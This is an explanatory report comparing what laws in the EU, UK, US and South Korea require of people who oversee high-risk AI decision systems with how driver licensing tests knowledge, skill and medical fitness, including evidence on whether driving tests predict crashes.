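# Qualification Requirements for People Who Oversee High-Stakes AI Systems

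## What does the law require of people who oversee AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person monitor an AI system in use and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. Lawmakers have made it a common safeguard for systems that influence who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, or how a hospital reads a scan. The overseer does not need to be an AI specialist. A caseworker, recruiter or radiologist becomes an overseer when an employer adds an AI system to their existing job.

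Many laws now require an overseer, but few specify what the overseer must know, be able to do or prove. By contrast, before a person may drive alone on a public road, a licensing authority typically requires them to pass a theory test and a practical test and to give some assurance about their eyesight and health, and it can withdraw the licence later. This makes driving a useful comparison, though an imperfect one, since a driver controls the machine directly and an overseer mostly watches a machine that runs itself.

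Suppose an official in a benefits agency reviews claims that an AI system has flagged as possible fraud. The official sees a risk score, some of the factors behind it and the claimant's file, then decides whether to stop the payment, open an investigation or clear the claim. A rule can require three things of this official that are easily confused: competence, fitness and authority. Competence is the knowledge and skill the task needs, which a person can learn and an examiner can test. For example, the official needs to know what the score measures and read a file well enough to see that an odd pattern of income has an innocent cause. Fitness is the physical and mental capacity to do the task safely, which includes seeing the screen properly and still paying attention at the two-hundredth file of the day. Authority is the power, in practice as well as on paper, to overrule or stop the system.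 An official who is allowed to clear flags has less authority if a manager counts the clearances and asks about each one.

An official can have authority, competence or fitness without having the other two. Driver licensing focuses on competence and fitness because the driver already controls the car. The texts on AI oversight mention authority repeatedly, usually mention competence without defining it, and rarely mention fitness.

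### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system and assigns the overseer. Here the deployer is the benefits agency. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring, credit and medical devices. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, also covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so the official's fraud-scoring tool would very probably count as high-risk.

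Article 14 binds the provider. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively during use, and the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, as the German engineering association VDE explained in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under Article 14(4), the overseer must be in a position, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

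- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation well enough to notice when something is off. The official would need to know, say, that the tool had few self-employed claimants in its training data.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of fraud, or only that the claim ranks above 80% of the others.
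- Decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers competence (understanding, awareness and interpretation) and authority (overriding and stopping), but not fitness. More importantly, the provider only has to *enable* overseers to do these things. It can meet that duty with an intelligible interface, clear instructions and a working stop control, whoever the overseer is. When *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) was published, it was unsettled how anyone would verify even this, because the testing standards were still being prepared. The item on automation bias is also modest, since it covers only awareness of the tendency, and a person can be aware of it and still give in to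 it. Experiments are needed to establish whether awareness helps.

Article 14(5) adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing, for example, faces on a camera feed with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A wide exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person check does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. False matches in these fields can do a great deal of harm. A second reviewer adds protection only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If both see the same confident match on the same screen, and the second knows that the first has approved it, the second review may add little.

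Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act applies directly to the people who oversee AI systems. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not specify a test, level, certificate or renewal date, and it does not name an examiner. What is necessary depends on the system and the task, and the deployer makes the initial judgment. One agency might show its officials an hour of video, while another might require a week of supervised casework followed by an exam, and both could argue that they had complied. A supervisory authority could disagree with the first agency, but it would have no published performance standard to cite.

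There is a reasonable case for leaving the words open. High-risk systems range from exam marking to medical imaging, and knowing how to spot a bad fraud flag is of no use to someone checking a scan. Driving tests can be uniform because cars have much the same controls and share the same roads, but no single examination could serve all AI overseers. This is a much weaker argument against requiring each deployer to define the competence it considers necessary and show that its overseers have it. Article 26(2) does not spell out that requirement either.

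The Act's oversight duties also do not apply in full to every product. Only a few of its articles apply to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include motor vehicles and aircraft, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. A person who supervises an automated car therefore comes under transport law. The provision appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, a further provision allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where sectoral law protects people at least as well, and the European Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the provider's design duty could shrink for some products while the deployer's duty to assign competent people stayed the same.

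### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Two of the regulation's changes matter for overseers.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. They now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to a notice from Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the readiness of supporting material, but A&O Shearman notes that the legislators set fixed dates instead. The duty to assign competent overseers will therefore begin even if nobody has explained by then what competence means.

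The other change concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people make informed use of AI and recognise its risks. Article 4 covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy. Under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still consider each person's technical knowledge, experience and training, and the people on whom the system is to be used.

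A&O Shearman called the result an "obligation of means", in contrast to a purely voluntary model. A deployer must make an effort, but failure of that effort is not in itself a breach. This moves the law further from a licensing model such as the driving test, which learners have to pass regardless of how much instruction they have had. The old wording did not require a test either, though "sufficient level" implied that some level was too low.

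On a plain reading, the new sentence limits only the duty in Article 4. An agency could not rely on it to defend an incompetent overseer under Article 26(2), which requires the individual to have the "necessary" competence, whatever training the agency provides. Until 2 December 2027, however, the benefits agency does not have to give the official oversight training under Article 26, and the Act's only general training duty in force is the Article 4 duty that legislators have just softened. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply with that duty, and the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must adopt recommendations that draw on European competence frameworks. Those recommendations might one day give regulators common terms for levels of skill, but they would not make those levels legal minimums.

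### The missing detail: standards and guidance

European product law usually leaves detail to technical standards, and the AI Act does too. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For some time, the relevant draft for human oversight was EN 18229-1. The Serbian standards institute's entry for it, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), describes a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Spanish AI supervisor's guidance, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), still referred to that document and offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards arrive.

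The standards committee has since split the draft. EN 18229-1 now covers only logging. This part, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is scheduled for 30 May 2027. Oversight has moved to a separate Part 3, prEN 18229-3, so older references to EN 18229-1 for rules on overseers are out of date. The German public enquiry on Part 3 ran until 7 October 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

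DIN's table of contents for Part 3 lists clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, training material for "designated persons" (the overseers), the review of oversight assignments, and overload. The word "competency" appears in only one heading, "Manual reviewer competency requirements". That clause is in the section on remote biometric identification, next to one on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. This layout suggests that the two-person check of Article 14(5) would get a dedicated competence clause, but that the clause would not cover the benefits official.

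The intended readership supports the same conclusion. Part 3 is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the draft. That description fits providers better than most deployers. VDE, writing before the split was complete, expected the standard to have providers state competency requirements for the deployer's staff in the instructions for use. This could work well, since the provider knows where the system fails. But asking for highly trained overseers makes a product more expensive to use, so providers have a commercial reason to ask for little training.

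The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, but the Commission appears to have issued no comparable guidance on Article 14 or Article 26. Comments on the draft were open until 23 June 2026, and *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported no date for a final version. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* notes that, under the draft, putting a human in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category, so having an official involved does not exempt the benefits agency from the Act's duties.

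### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect a person when they are based solely on automated processing. These restrictions do not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation has a motive to overstate the human's role.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, warns in its guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the rules "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). It also asks for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Authority and competence later became two of the three conditions in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but neither the guidelines nor the Act defines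 them.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The parallel provision for police and other law-enforcement processing, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, but contains nothing on the reviewer's knowledge.

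The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fills some of the gap. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* focuses on whether a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Under the draft guidance in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice, the reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* highlights that phrase. "Qualified" is stronger than anything in Article 26(2), though the draft does not specify a particular qualification.

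The ICO's findings on recruitment show the limits of legal requirements about the person overseeing a system. Most of the employers it approached believed that their hiring tools merely supported human decisions, but the evidence often pointed to solely automated ones. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score and has full power to overrule the tool, but reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated decisions. On paper, the manager would satisfy all of Article 26(2), having the competence, training and authority it requires. The problem was the volume of applications and the order in which the manager read them, which a certificate would not have changed.

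### The United States and South Korea

American federal agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB). It attaches extra duties to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact, so it would normally cover an American counterpart of the benefits official.

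For these systems, an agency must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. Of these binding texts, this one comes closest to a driving licence, because it requires assessment as well as training and requires both periodically. However, the agency chooses the interval, content and standard, and may assess its own staff. Its chief AI officer can also waive the requirement for a particular system, with a written justification and a public summary, and small pilot programmes are exempt under certain conditions. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

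Much then depends on what counts as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the federal personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI uses which support the evaluation of applicants, or quality control before a job offer, probably fall outside a category that calls for closer risk management. That seems to be the memorandum's high-impact category. If so, a federal recruiter who works from AI evaluations may need no periodic assessment. Under the EU Act, the same recruiter would be overseeing a system in one of the listed high-risk areas.

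South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is even less detailed. Article 34 requires businesses that develop high-impact AI, or offer products and services built on it, to provide for human management and supervision of the system, but it doesn't require the people supervising to have any particular competence.

### The most detailed description of an overseer

The fullest account of what an overseer needs is a non-binding document, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published it in May. Institutions can use it to assess themselves, but the EDPS expressly declined to offer it as a test of legal compliance. The checklist builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which argued that adding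 a human to a process does not in itself improve outcomes.

On competence, the checklist calls for mandatory training before work begins, with exercises based on known failures, and for an up-to-date matrix of the skills each role requires. It recommends that institutions periodically test how well people decide without the system's help, and that they insert simulated anomalies into the work and record how accurately and quickly each operator responds. Institutions should also reconsider the oversight arrangements when they update the system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. Driving licences have no real equivalent of this last point, because a different car does not usually make new kinds of mistake.

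An auditor could also check whether operators have the authority to intervene. The job description should state that the operator may override the system. Operators should be able to halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, and be protected from reprisals for doing so. The institution should log and analyse every override. The benefits official whose manager disapproves of clearing flags could then cite these provisions.

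The checklist also comes close to setting fitness requirements. It proposes a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks to prevent habituation, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. These are all conditions on the job, and the EDPS did not propose screening operators for eyesight, attention or health, as a licensing authority might screen a driver. The advantage of limiting the number of files per shift is that it protects every official's attention without excluding anyone.

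## How do licensing systems decide who may drive?

A driving licence depends on separate checks because drivers can be dangerous for unrelated reasons. One applicant may not know who has priority at a junction, another may know the rules but be unable to control the car, and a third may drive well but have epilepsy.

EU law covers most of these checks. Member states still work under Directive 2006/126/EC, but *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) will replace it. Legislators adopted the new directive on 22 October 2025. Member states have until 26 November 2028 to write it into national law and must apply most of it from 26 November 2029, when the 2006 directive lapses.

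### Tests of knowledge and skill

The theory test checks whether an applicant knows the rules of the road and understands the risks, such as longer braking distances in snow or the effect of fatigue on reaction time. Each member state writes its own questions but must cover a common list of topics. The new directive adds driver assistance and automated driving to the list. Applicants will have to know where such systems can operate, that a system may issue a request for the driver to take over, and what the driver must still do while the system is active. These topics concern the oversight of an AI system and resemble the items in Article 14 of the AI Act. A correct written answer shows that an applicant knows about take-over requests, but not that they would respond to one in time.

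The road test checks whether the applicant can apply the knowledge. Car drivers must drive on the road for at least 25 minutes, and lorry and bus drivers for at least 45. The examiner watches how the applicant handles junctions, bends, lane changes and the distance to other vehicles, and asks for at least two set manoeuvres, one of them in reverse. An applicant who makes an error that immediately endangers anyone fails, even if the examiner did not have to intervene and the rest of the drive was good.

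In *Comparison of visual requirements and regulations for obtaining a driving license*, Kobal and Hawlina (2022) call the official road test valid by definition for judging drivers with impaired sight, since it takes place in the situation the examiner wants to know about. That seems a little generous, because a short drive beside an examiner shows what people can do when they are trying hard, but is weaker evidence of how they will drive alone at night a year later.

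Hazard perception is the ability to notice a developing danger early enough to act. In Britain, applicants watch video clips and click when they see a hazard develop. EU law requires no separate test, though hazard perception is among the theory topics. On the road, the examiner can assess an applicant's reaction to a hazard only if one happens to arise, because examiners cannot stage dangers such as a child running out between parked cars. The new directive lets member states use simulators to assess hazard perception. An assessor of AI overseers would face the same difficulty, because the events that matter most are rare and the assessor would have to stage them.

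The directive also regulates the examiners. A car examiner must be at least 23, have held a licence for three years, earn an initial qualification and attend periodic training. Examiners may not work as commercial driving instructors at the same time, which removes one reason to pass weak candidates. By contrast, American agencies and European deployers may decide for themselves whether their AI overseers are qualified.

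### Eyesight and medical standards

A person can learn to drive well and still be unfit to drive. Annex III, which carries the medical standards in both directives, divides drivers into two groups. Group 1 drives cars and motorcycles, while Group 2 drives lorries and buses and must meet stricter limits. The new directive's standards include the following:

| Condition | Cars and motorcycles | Lorries and buses |
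|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of sight, with glasses if needed (1.0 is roughly normal) | 0.5 with both eyes together | 0.8 in the better eye and 0.1 in the worse |
| Horizontal field of vision | At least 120 degrees | At least 160 degrees |
| First unprovoked seizure | Six months without another | Five years without another, and without anti-epileptic drugs |
| Epilepsy | One year without seizures | Ten years without seizures or anti-epileptic drugs |
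| Implanted defibrillator | Possible with medical authorisation | Refused, save in exceptional cases with medical support |

National authorities may shorten some of the seizure-free periods for people with a good prognosis. Wolfgang Glatzel, a German driver with poor sight in one eye, challenged a limit like the eyesight rule for lorry drivers in the EU's Court of Justice. The *2023 Canadian Cardiovascular Society Guidelines on the Fitness to Drive* give the usual argument for stricter limits, which is that commercial drivers spend longer at the wheel, use larger vehicles and may carry passengers.

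One eyesight test measures visual acuity, or sharpness of sight, which matters for reading signs and picking out detail straight ahead. Another measures the field of vision, which matters for noticing a pedestrian at the kerb or a car in the next lane. But the exact cut-offs have weak support. Kobal and Hawlina found no clear scientific rationale for the various minimum fields that European countries apply. The countries' common rule forbids defects in the central 20 degrees but doesn't specify how many missed points of light make a defect, so countries interpret it differently. When researchers sent the same 15 patients' results to experts in different countries, the experts agreed only moderately on who should pass.

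The legal standards may also leave out the abilities that matter most. In *Visual attention outperforms visual-perceptual parameters required by law*, Grundler and Strasburger (2020) gave 84 drivers aged 60 to 91 a set of vision and psychological tests, then a one-hour road test. Measures of selective and divided attention predicted their driving better than acuity, field of vision or contrast sensitivity did. However, all the drivers already met the legal minimum for acuity, and the study excluded people with significant loss of visual field. The results therefore show that small differences above the limit matter little, but not how people below the limit would drive. The tests were also much better at identifying good drivers than bad ones, which is a serious weakness for deciding who loses a licence.

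Authorities also have to find out who has a medical condition. By default, the new directive requires a medical examination before the first licence and at each renewal. For car and motorcycle drivers, a member state may instead use a self-assessment form covering the Annex III conditions, a national system that detects significant changes in health after the licence is issued, or both. First-time applicants still need an eyesight assessment, and anyone whose answers suggest a listed condition must have a medical examination. Lorry and bus drivers cannot use the form in place of an examination.

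A self-assessment form is cheap, but it depends on drivers being honest and knowing that something is wrong. Kobal and Hawlina cite a study in which people with different degrees of visual field loss gave similar ratings of their own driving skills. A form that asks about diagnoses instead of driving skill avoids part of this problem, but it will still miss undiagnosed conditions.

### How to calculate a medical limit

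A medical standard needs a cut-off, which can be set in several ways. German authorities order psychological tests when they have reason to doubt a driver, and these tests use a relative pass mark. A driver must reach the 16th percentile of a reference sample on every test (Grundler and Strasburger). About one in six people from that sample would fail any given test, whether or not they were dangerous.

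Canadian heart specialists instead tried to work backwards from the harm a driver might cause. The Canadian Cardiovascular Society's *Assessment of the Cardiac Patient for Fitness to Drive and Fly* (2003) built on a formula from an earlier task force, and the British Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annex A* reproduces the derivation:

**Risk of harm = TD × V × SCI × Ac**

The result is the yearly chance that a driver's sudden illness will kill or injure somebody else. The four factors are:

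- TD is the share of time a person spends driving. The task force assumed 0.25 for a commercial driver, or six hours a day, and 0.04 for a private driver, or about an hour a day.
- V reflects the damage the vehicle can do. It is 1 for a heavy lorry and 0.28 for a private car. Commercial drivers were involved in about 2% of Canadian road accidents but about 7.2% of fatal ones, and 2 divided by 7.2 is roughly 0.28.
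- SCI is the chance of sudden cardiac incapacitation within a year, for example from a cardiac arrest or a faint.
- Ac is the chance that such an event kills or injures another person. The task force used 0.02, because fewer than 2% of reported incidents in which a Canadian driver died suddenly or lost consciousness had done so.

The task force still needed to know how much risk was acceptable, and no Canadian authority had published a figure. So it inferred one from existing practice. Guidelines already allowed a lorry driver to return to work three months after a heart attack, given a good exercise test, no limiting symptoms and no disqualifying heart rhythm. The task force put such a driver's chance of sudden incapacitation at 1% a year:

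0.25 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 a year

Canada already let this person drive, so the task force treated 1 in 20,000 as acceptable. It then asked how high a private driver's medical risk could go before reaching the same total:

0.04 × 0.28 × SCI × 0.02 = 0.00005, so SCI = 0.223

A private driver with a 22% chance of sudden incapacitation in the next year therefore poses no more risk to others than a lorry driver with a 1% chance. For a taxi driver, who works long hours in a light vehicle, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.6%.

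The figure of 0.02 does not affect the 22% limit because it appears in both calculations and cancels out, leaving 0.01 × 0.25 ÷ (0.04 × 0.28). If the true figure were twice as high, the acceptable risk would be 1 in 10,000, but the private driver's limit would stay the same. Driving time, however, strongly affects the limit. A private driver who drives two hours a day should have a limit of 11%, yet the guidelines apply one limit to all private drivers.

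The benchmark is the weakest part of the derivation. The 2003 report itself called the standard arbitrary, based only on what had been acceptable historically. In its 2023 guidelines, the Canadian Cardiovascular Society kept both limits and noted that no licensing jurisdiction had put an acceptable level of risk into law. It also acknowledged that its evidence does not establish how often people with these heart conditions crash, or whether stopping them from driving helps. The formula's main advantage is consistency. Once a society has accepted one driver, the formula can identify others who pose the same risk, and a panel that wants to treat them differently has to give a reason.

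### Restrictions, renewal and withdrawal

Licensing authorities also limit what people may do after they pass, which helps with problems that a short test is bad at finding, such as inexperience and recklessness. Under the new directive, 17-year-olds can get a car licence but must drive with an experienced companion until they turn 18. The companion must be at least 24, have held a licence for more than five years and have had no driving ban in the last five. New drivers of any age face a probationary period of at least two years, with stricter rules or penalties for drink-driving.

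Other restrictions depend on the individual driver. A code on the licence may limit a driver to daytime journeys, a certain radius from home or a maximum speed. Codes can also require glasses, a hand-operated brake or an alcohol interlock, which prevents the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The authority can therefore restrict a licence to suit the driver's problem instead of refusing it. Someone who sees badly at dusk, for example, can still be allowed to drive during the day.

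Renewal is mainly a check on fitness. Car licences will last 15 years, or 10 where they double as identity cards, and lorry and bus licences will last five. Member states may shorten the period for drivers aged 65 and over. The directive makes renewal depend on continuing fitness and on residence, and drivers do not have to retake the theory or road test. A person who passed at 18 may therefore never have to demonstrate driving skill again, even though cars have since acquired new automated systems.

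National practice under the 2006 directive varied widely. *Driving licences and medical screening in old age* (Siren and Haustein, 2015) found that 21 of 27 EU countries required proof of fitness at renewal, usually a doctor's certificate, while the United Kingdom relied on drivers' own reports. In 18 countries the renewal period depended on age, although the paper found no evidence that the benefits of age-based screening outweighed the drawbacks.

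A driver's health can change during a long renewal period, so seven of Canada's ten provinces and all three territories require doctors to report patients who may be unfit to drive. These reports help only if the licensing authority acts on them quickly. The Canadian Cardiovascular Society describes an Ontario case in which a driver was injured in a crash ten days after leaving a psychiatric hospital and sued a doctor for not reporting the condition. The court dismissed the claim because a ban would probably not have reached the driver in time. An expert witness said the authority had been taking an average of 88 days just to confirm that it had received such reports.

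Licensing systems also use penalty points to deal with conduct. A driver typically collects points for offences such as speeding and loses the licence at a set total, so several minor offences can reveal a pattern that a single one would not. The directive leaves the design of such schemes to national law, but it generally stops a person who has lost a licence in one member state from getting one in another. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2206 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), adopted on the same day, adds rules on certain driving disqualifications.

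### Possible counterparts for AI overseers

Most parts of this system have a plausible counterpart in AI oversight, though some would be much harder to build than others.

| Driver licensing | Possible counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Theory test | Questions on what the system's output means, where it tends to fail and how to stop it | Each system needs its own questions, and an update can make them obsolete |
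| Road test | Supervised decisions on past cases, including some that call for an override | The assessor must know the right answers |
| Hazard perception test | Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases | People who expect a test may look harder than usual |
| Eyesight and medical standards | Limits on workload, plus any capacity the task really requires | Careless standards would exclude disabled people who could do the job |
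| Licence categories | Authorisation for a named system and type of decision | Staff who change systems need a new authorisation |
| Accompanied driving and probation | An experienced colleague checks a new overseer's decisions | The colleague may trust the system too much as well |
| Restriction codes | A smaller caseload, or only decisions that are easy to reverse | Somebody must sort the cases correctly beforehand |
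| Renewal | Reassessment at intervals and after major updates | Providers may update a system several times a year |
| Penalty points and withdrawal | A record of missed errors that leads to retraining or removal | Many errors never come to light |

This could be quite modest for the benefits official in the earlier example. Before working alone, the official might answer questions about the risk score and decide 50 old claims whose true outcomes the agency has established. A colleague could then check the official's first few hundred decisions. When the provider retrains the model, the agency would repeat the exercise with new claims chosen to reflect the model's new mistakes.

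Renewal for AI overseers, however, would have to put more emphasis on competence. Driver licensing rechecks fitness but mostly doesn't retest competence, which is reasonable when cars and roads change slowly. An update to an AI system, by contrast, can make an overseer's training obsolete.

### Where the comparison strains

Driving is nearly one standard task. The EU has 15 licence categories, but a person who can drive one family car can drive nearly any other after a few minutes. Oversight tasks vary too much for a common test of skill. A general "AI driver's licence" could cover background knowledge such as automation bias, but it could not certify anyone to oversee a particular system.

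A driver also acts continuously, so even a short road test gives the examiner plenty to observe. Overseers mostly wait or review. Suppose the benefits official handles 200 flags in an eight-hour day, and one flag in 100 is wrong in a way the file would reveal. In 25 minutes the official would review about ten files, and there is a 90% chance that none would contain a wrong flag. To see the official face 20 wrong flags, an assessor would have to watch for about ten working days. The assessor could seed 20 errors into one day's files, but then one file in ten would contain a mistake, and the official might be more alert than usual.

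Driving errors are usually visible too. An examiner can see a car drift out of its lane, and the driver often notices and learns from it. If the official wrongly stops a payment, the mistake may surface months later on appeal, or never if there is no appeal. If the official clears a fraudulent claim, probably nobody will find out. A points scheme based on known errors would punish the mistakes that people complain about and miss the rest. It could also lead officials to agree with the system, because an override that turns out badly is easier to blame on them.

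The risk-of-harm formula only partly applies to AI oversight. Its factors have rough equivalents: the number of cases a person reviews, the stakes of each decision, the chance of missing an error and the chance that a missed error does harm. Demanding more of overseers where the stakes are higher would be sensible. But the formula also allows for a less reliable person who has less exposure, which works badly for decisions about individuals, because each claimant depends on the person who reviews their file, however few other files that person handles. If one official reviews 40,000 flags a year, of which 400 are wrong, and catches three quarters of the wrong ones, 100 claimants are still wrongly treated. A colleague who reviews 4,000 flags and misses all 40 wrong ones does less harm in total but is useless as an overseer.

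AI oversight also has no benchmark like the Canadian lorry driver, because there is no long-accepted rate of missed errors. The closest substitute might be the error rate of officials who decide without the system, where an agency has measured it.

Finally, a certificate would not give an overseer the authority to act, which a driver has as soon as they take the wheel. The benefits official would still need the agency's permission to clear a flag and enough time to read the file.

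## Do driving tests and medical screening reduce crashes?

Licensing authorities assume that requiring people to pass a test before they drive prevents crashes. This assumption combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that test scores predict later performance on the real task (predictive validity). The second is that requiring everyone to take the test reduces total harm.

A test can predict which drivers will crash without reducing crashes, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a test identifies dangerous drivers well, but anyone who fails can retake it every week until they pass. The dangerous drivers would start driving about a month later, and the number of crashes would hardly change. If they never passed and bought mopeds instead, deaths might rise. A test whose scores don't predict crashes could still prevent some, because learners practise for another 20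 hours to prepare for it, or because the cost and inconvenience deter some people from driving.

The two claims also require different studies. Researchers measure predictive validity by following people who have taken the same test and comparing their crashes by score. They measure the effect of a rule by comparing places or periods with and without it, which is harder because those places or periods also differ in many other ways.

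### Do hazard perception scores predict crashes?

The Australian state of Queensland added a video-based hazard perception test to its licensing system in 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that drivers who failed the test were 25% more likely than those who passed to have an "active" crash (one while the car was moving, but not parking or reversing) in the following year. This estimate was adjusted for age, sex and amount of driving, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 48%. Drivers who failed were also 17% more likely to have crashed before the test, while they held provisional licences.

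The 25% figure may make the test look slightly better than it is. The researchers chose the cut-off score that best balanced sensitivity (the share of unfit people a test fails) against specificity (the share of fit people it passes), rather than using an official pass mark. A cut-off fitted to one group's crashes will usually work less well for another group. The drivers also reported their own scores and crashes, as Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) point out in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies.

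Official records support the link between failing driving tests and crashing. Boufous, Ivers and colleagues (2011), in *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test*, matched 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales to their test results and to crashes reported to the police. Drivers who had failed the hazard test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (interval 1.27 to 2.63). For the road test, the relative risk was 1.79 (1.20 to 2.65), but only among drivers who had failed at least four times. Hazard-test failures predicted crashes better for men, whose relative risk was 2.5 after two failures, while repeated road-test failures predicted them better for women.

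Every driver in that study had eventually passed both tests, yet the weaker candidates still had a higher crash risk than the others. The results cannot show that poor hazard perception caused the extra crashes. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that repeated failure may partly reflect other characteristics, such as trouble understanding the language of the test or a willingness to take risks.

British evidence points the same way, but the difference is smaller. Wells and colleagues surveyed new drivers for the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year study that began with 42,851 learners. Drivers with high hazard scores reported 4.5% fewer relevant crashes than those with the lowest scores. This comparison somewhat understates how well the test predicts crashes, because it covered only people who had passed and the worst candidates were not yet driving alone.

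Thomas and colleagues (2016) gave young Californian drivers a hazard test before and after a training session, and neither score correlated with the crashes police recorded over the next year. Raftery and Wundersitz nevertheless conclude that hazard scores are related to crash risk, though they describe the evidence as limited. They consider the New South Wales results the best estimate because those results are based on official records. Austroads' *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety* (2026), which publicised the review, quotes a programme manager who said more confidently that drivers who are better at identifying and responding to risks "are more likely to drive safely". That is a fair description of the average, but it doesn't show how small some of the differences are.

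There are good reasons for the links between test scores and crashes to be weak. A crash depends partly on luck and on other people, and a driver with excellent hazard perception can still be hit from behind at a red light. A test also measures what people can do, while crashes depend heavily on what they choose to do. An older review by TRL, a British transport research organisation, separates driving skill from driving style, which includes habits such as speeding and following too closely. It cites a 1974 study in which licensed racing drivers, who were presumably skilled, had worse records on public roads than ordinary drivers.

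### Why a real difference sorts individuals badly

Suppose 1,000 new drivers take a hazard test and 200 fail, but the authority lets all of them drive for a year as an experiment. Eight of every 100 drivers who passed have a crash, compared with 10 of every 100 who failed, and nobody crashes twice. The crash rates are invented, but the 25% difference between them is the same as in Queensland.

| Test result | Crash within a year | No crash | Total |
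|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 64 | 736 | 800 |
| Failed | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All drivers | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

If the authority had barred the 200 drivers who failed from driving, it would have prevented 20 crashes. It would also have barred 180 people who would not have crashed that year, and the drivers who passed would still have had 64 crashes, about three quarters of the total.

If the authority had barred 200 people by lottery instead, it would have prevented about 17 crashes, because a random fifth of the drivers have about a fifth of the crashes. The test therefore accounts for only about three of the 20 crashes prevented, and the rest of the benefit comes from having fewer drivers.

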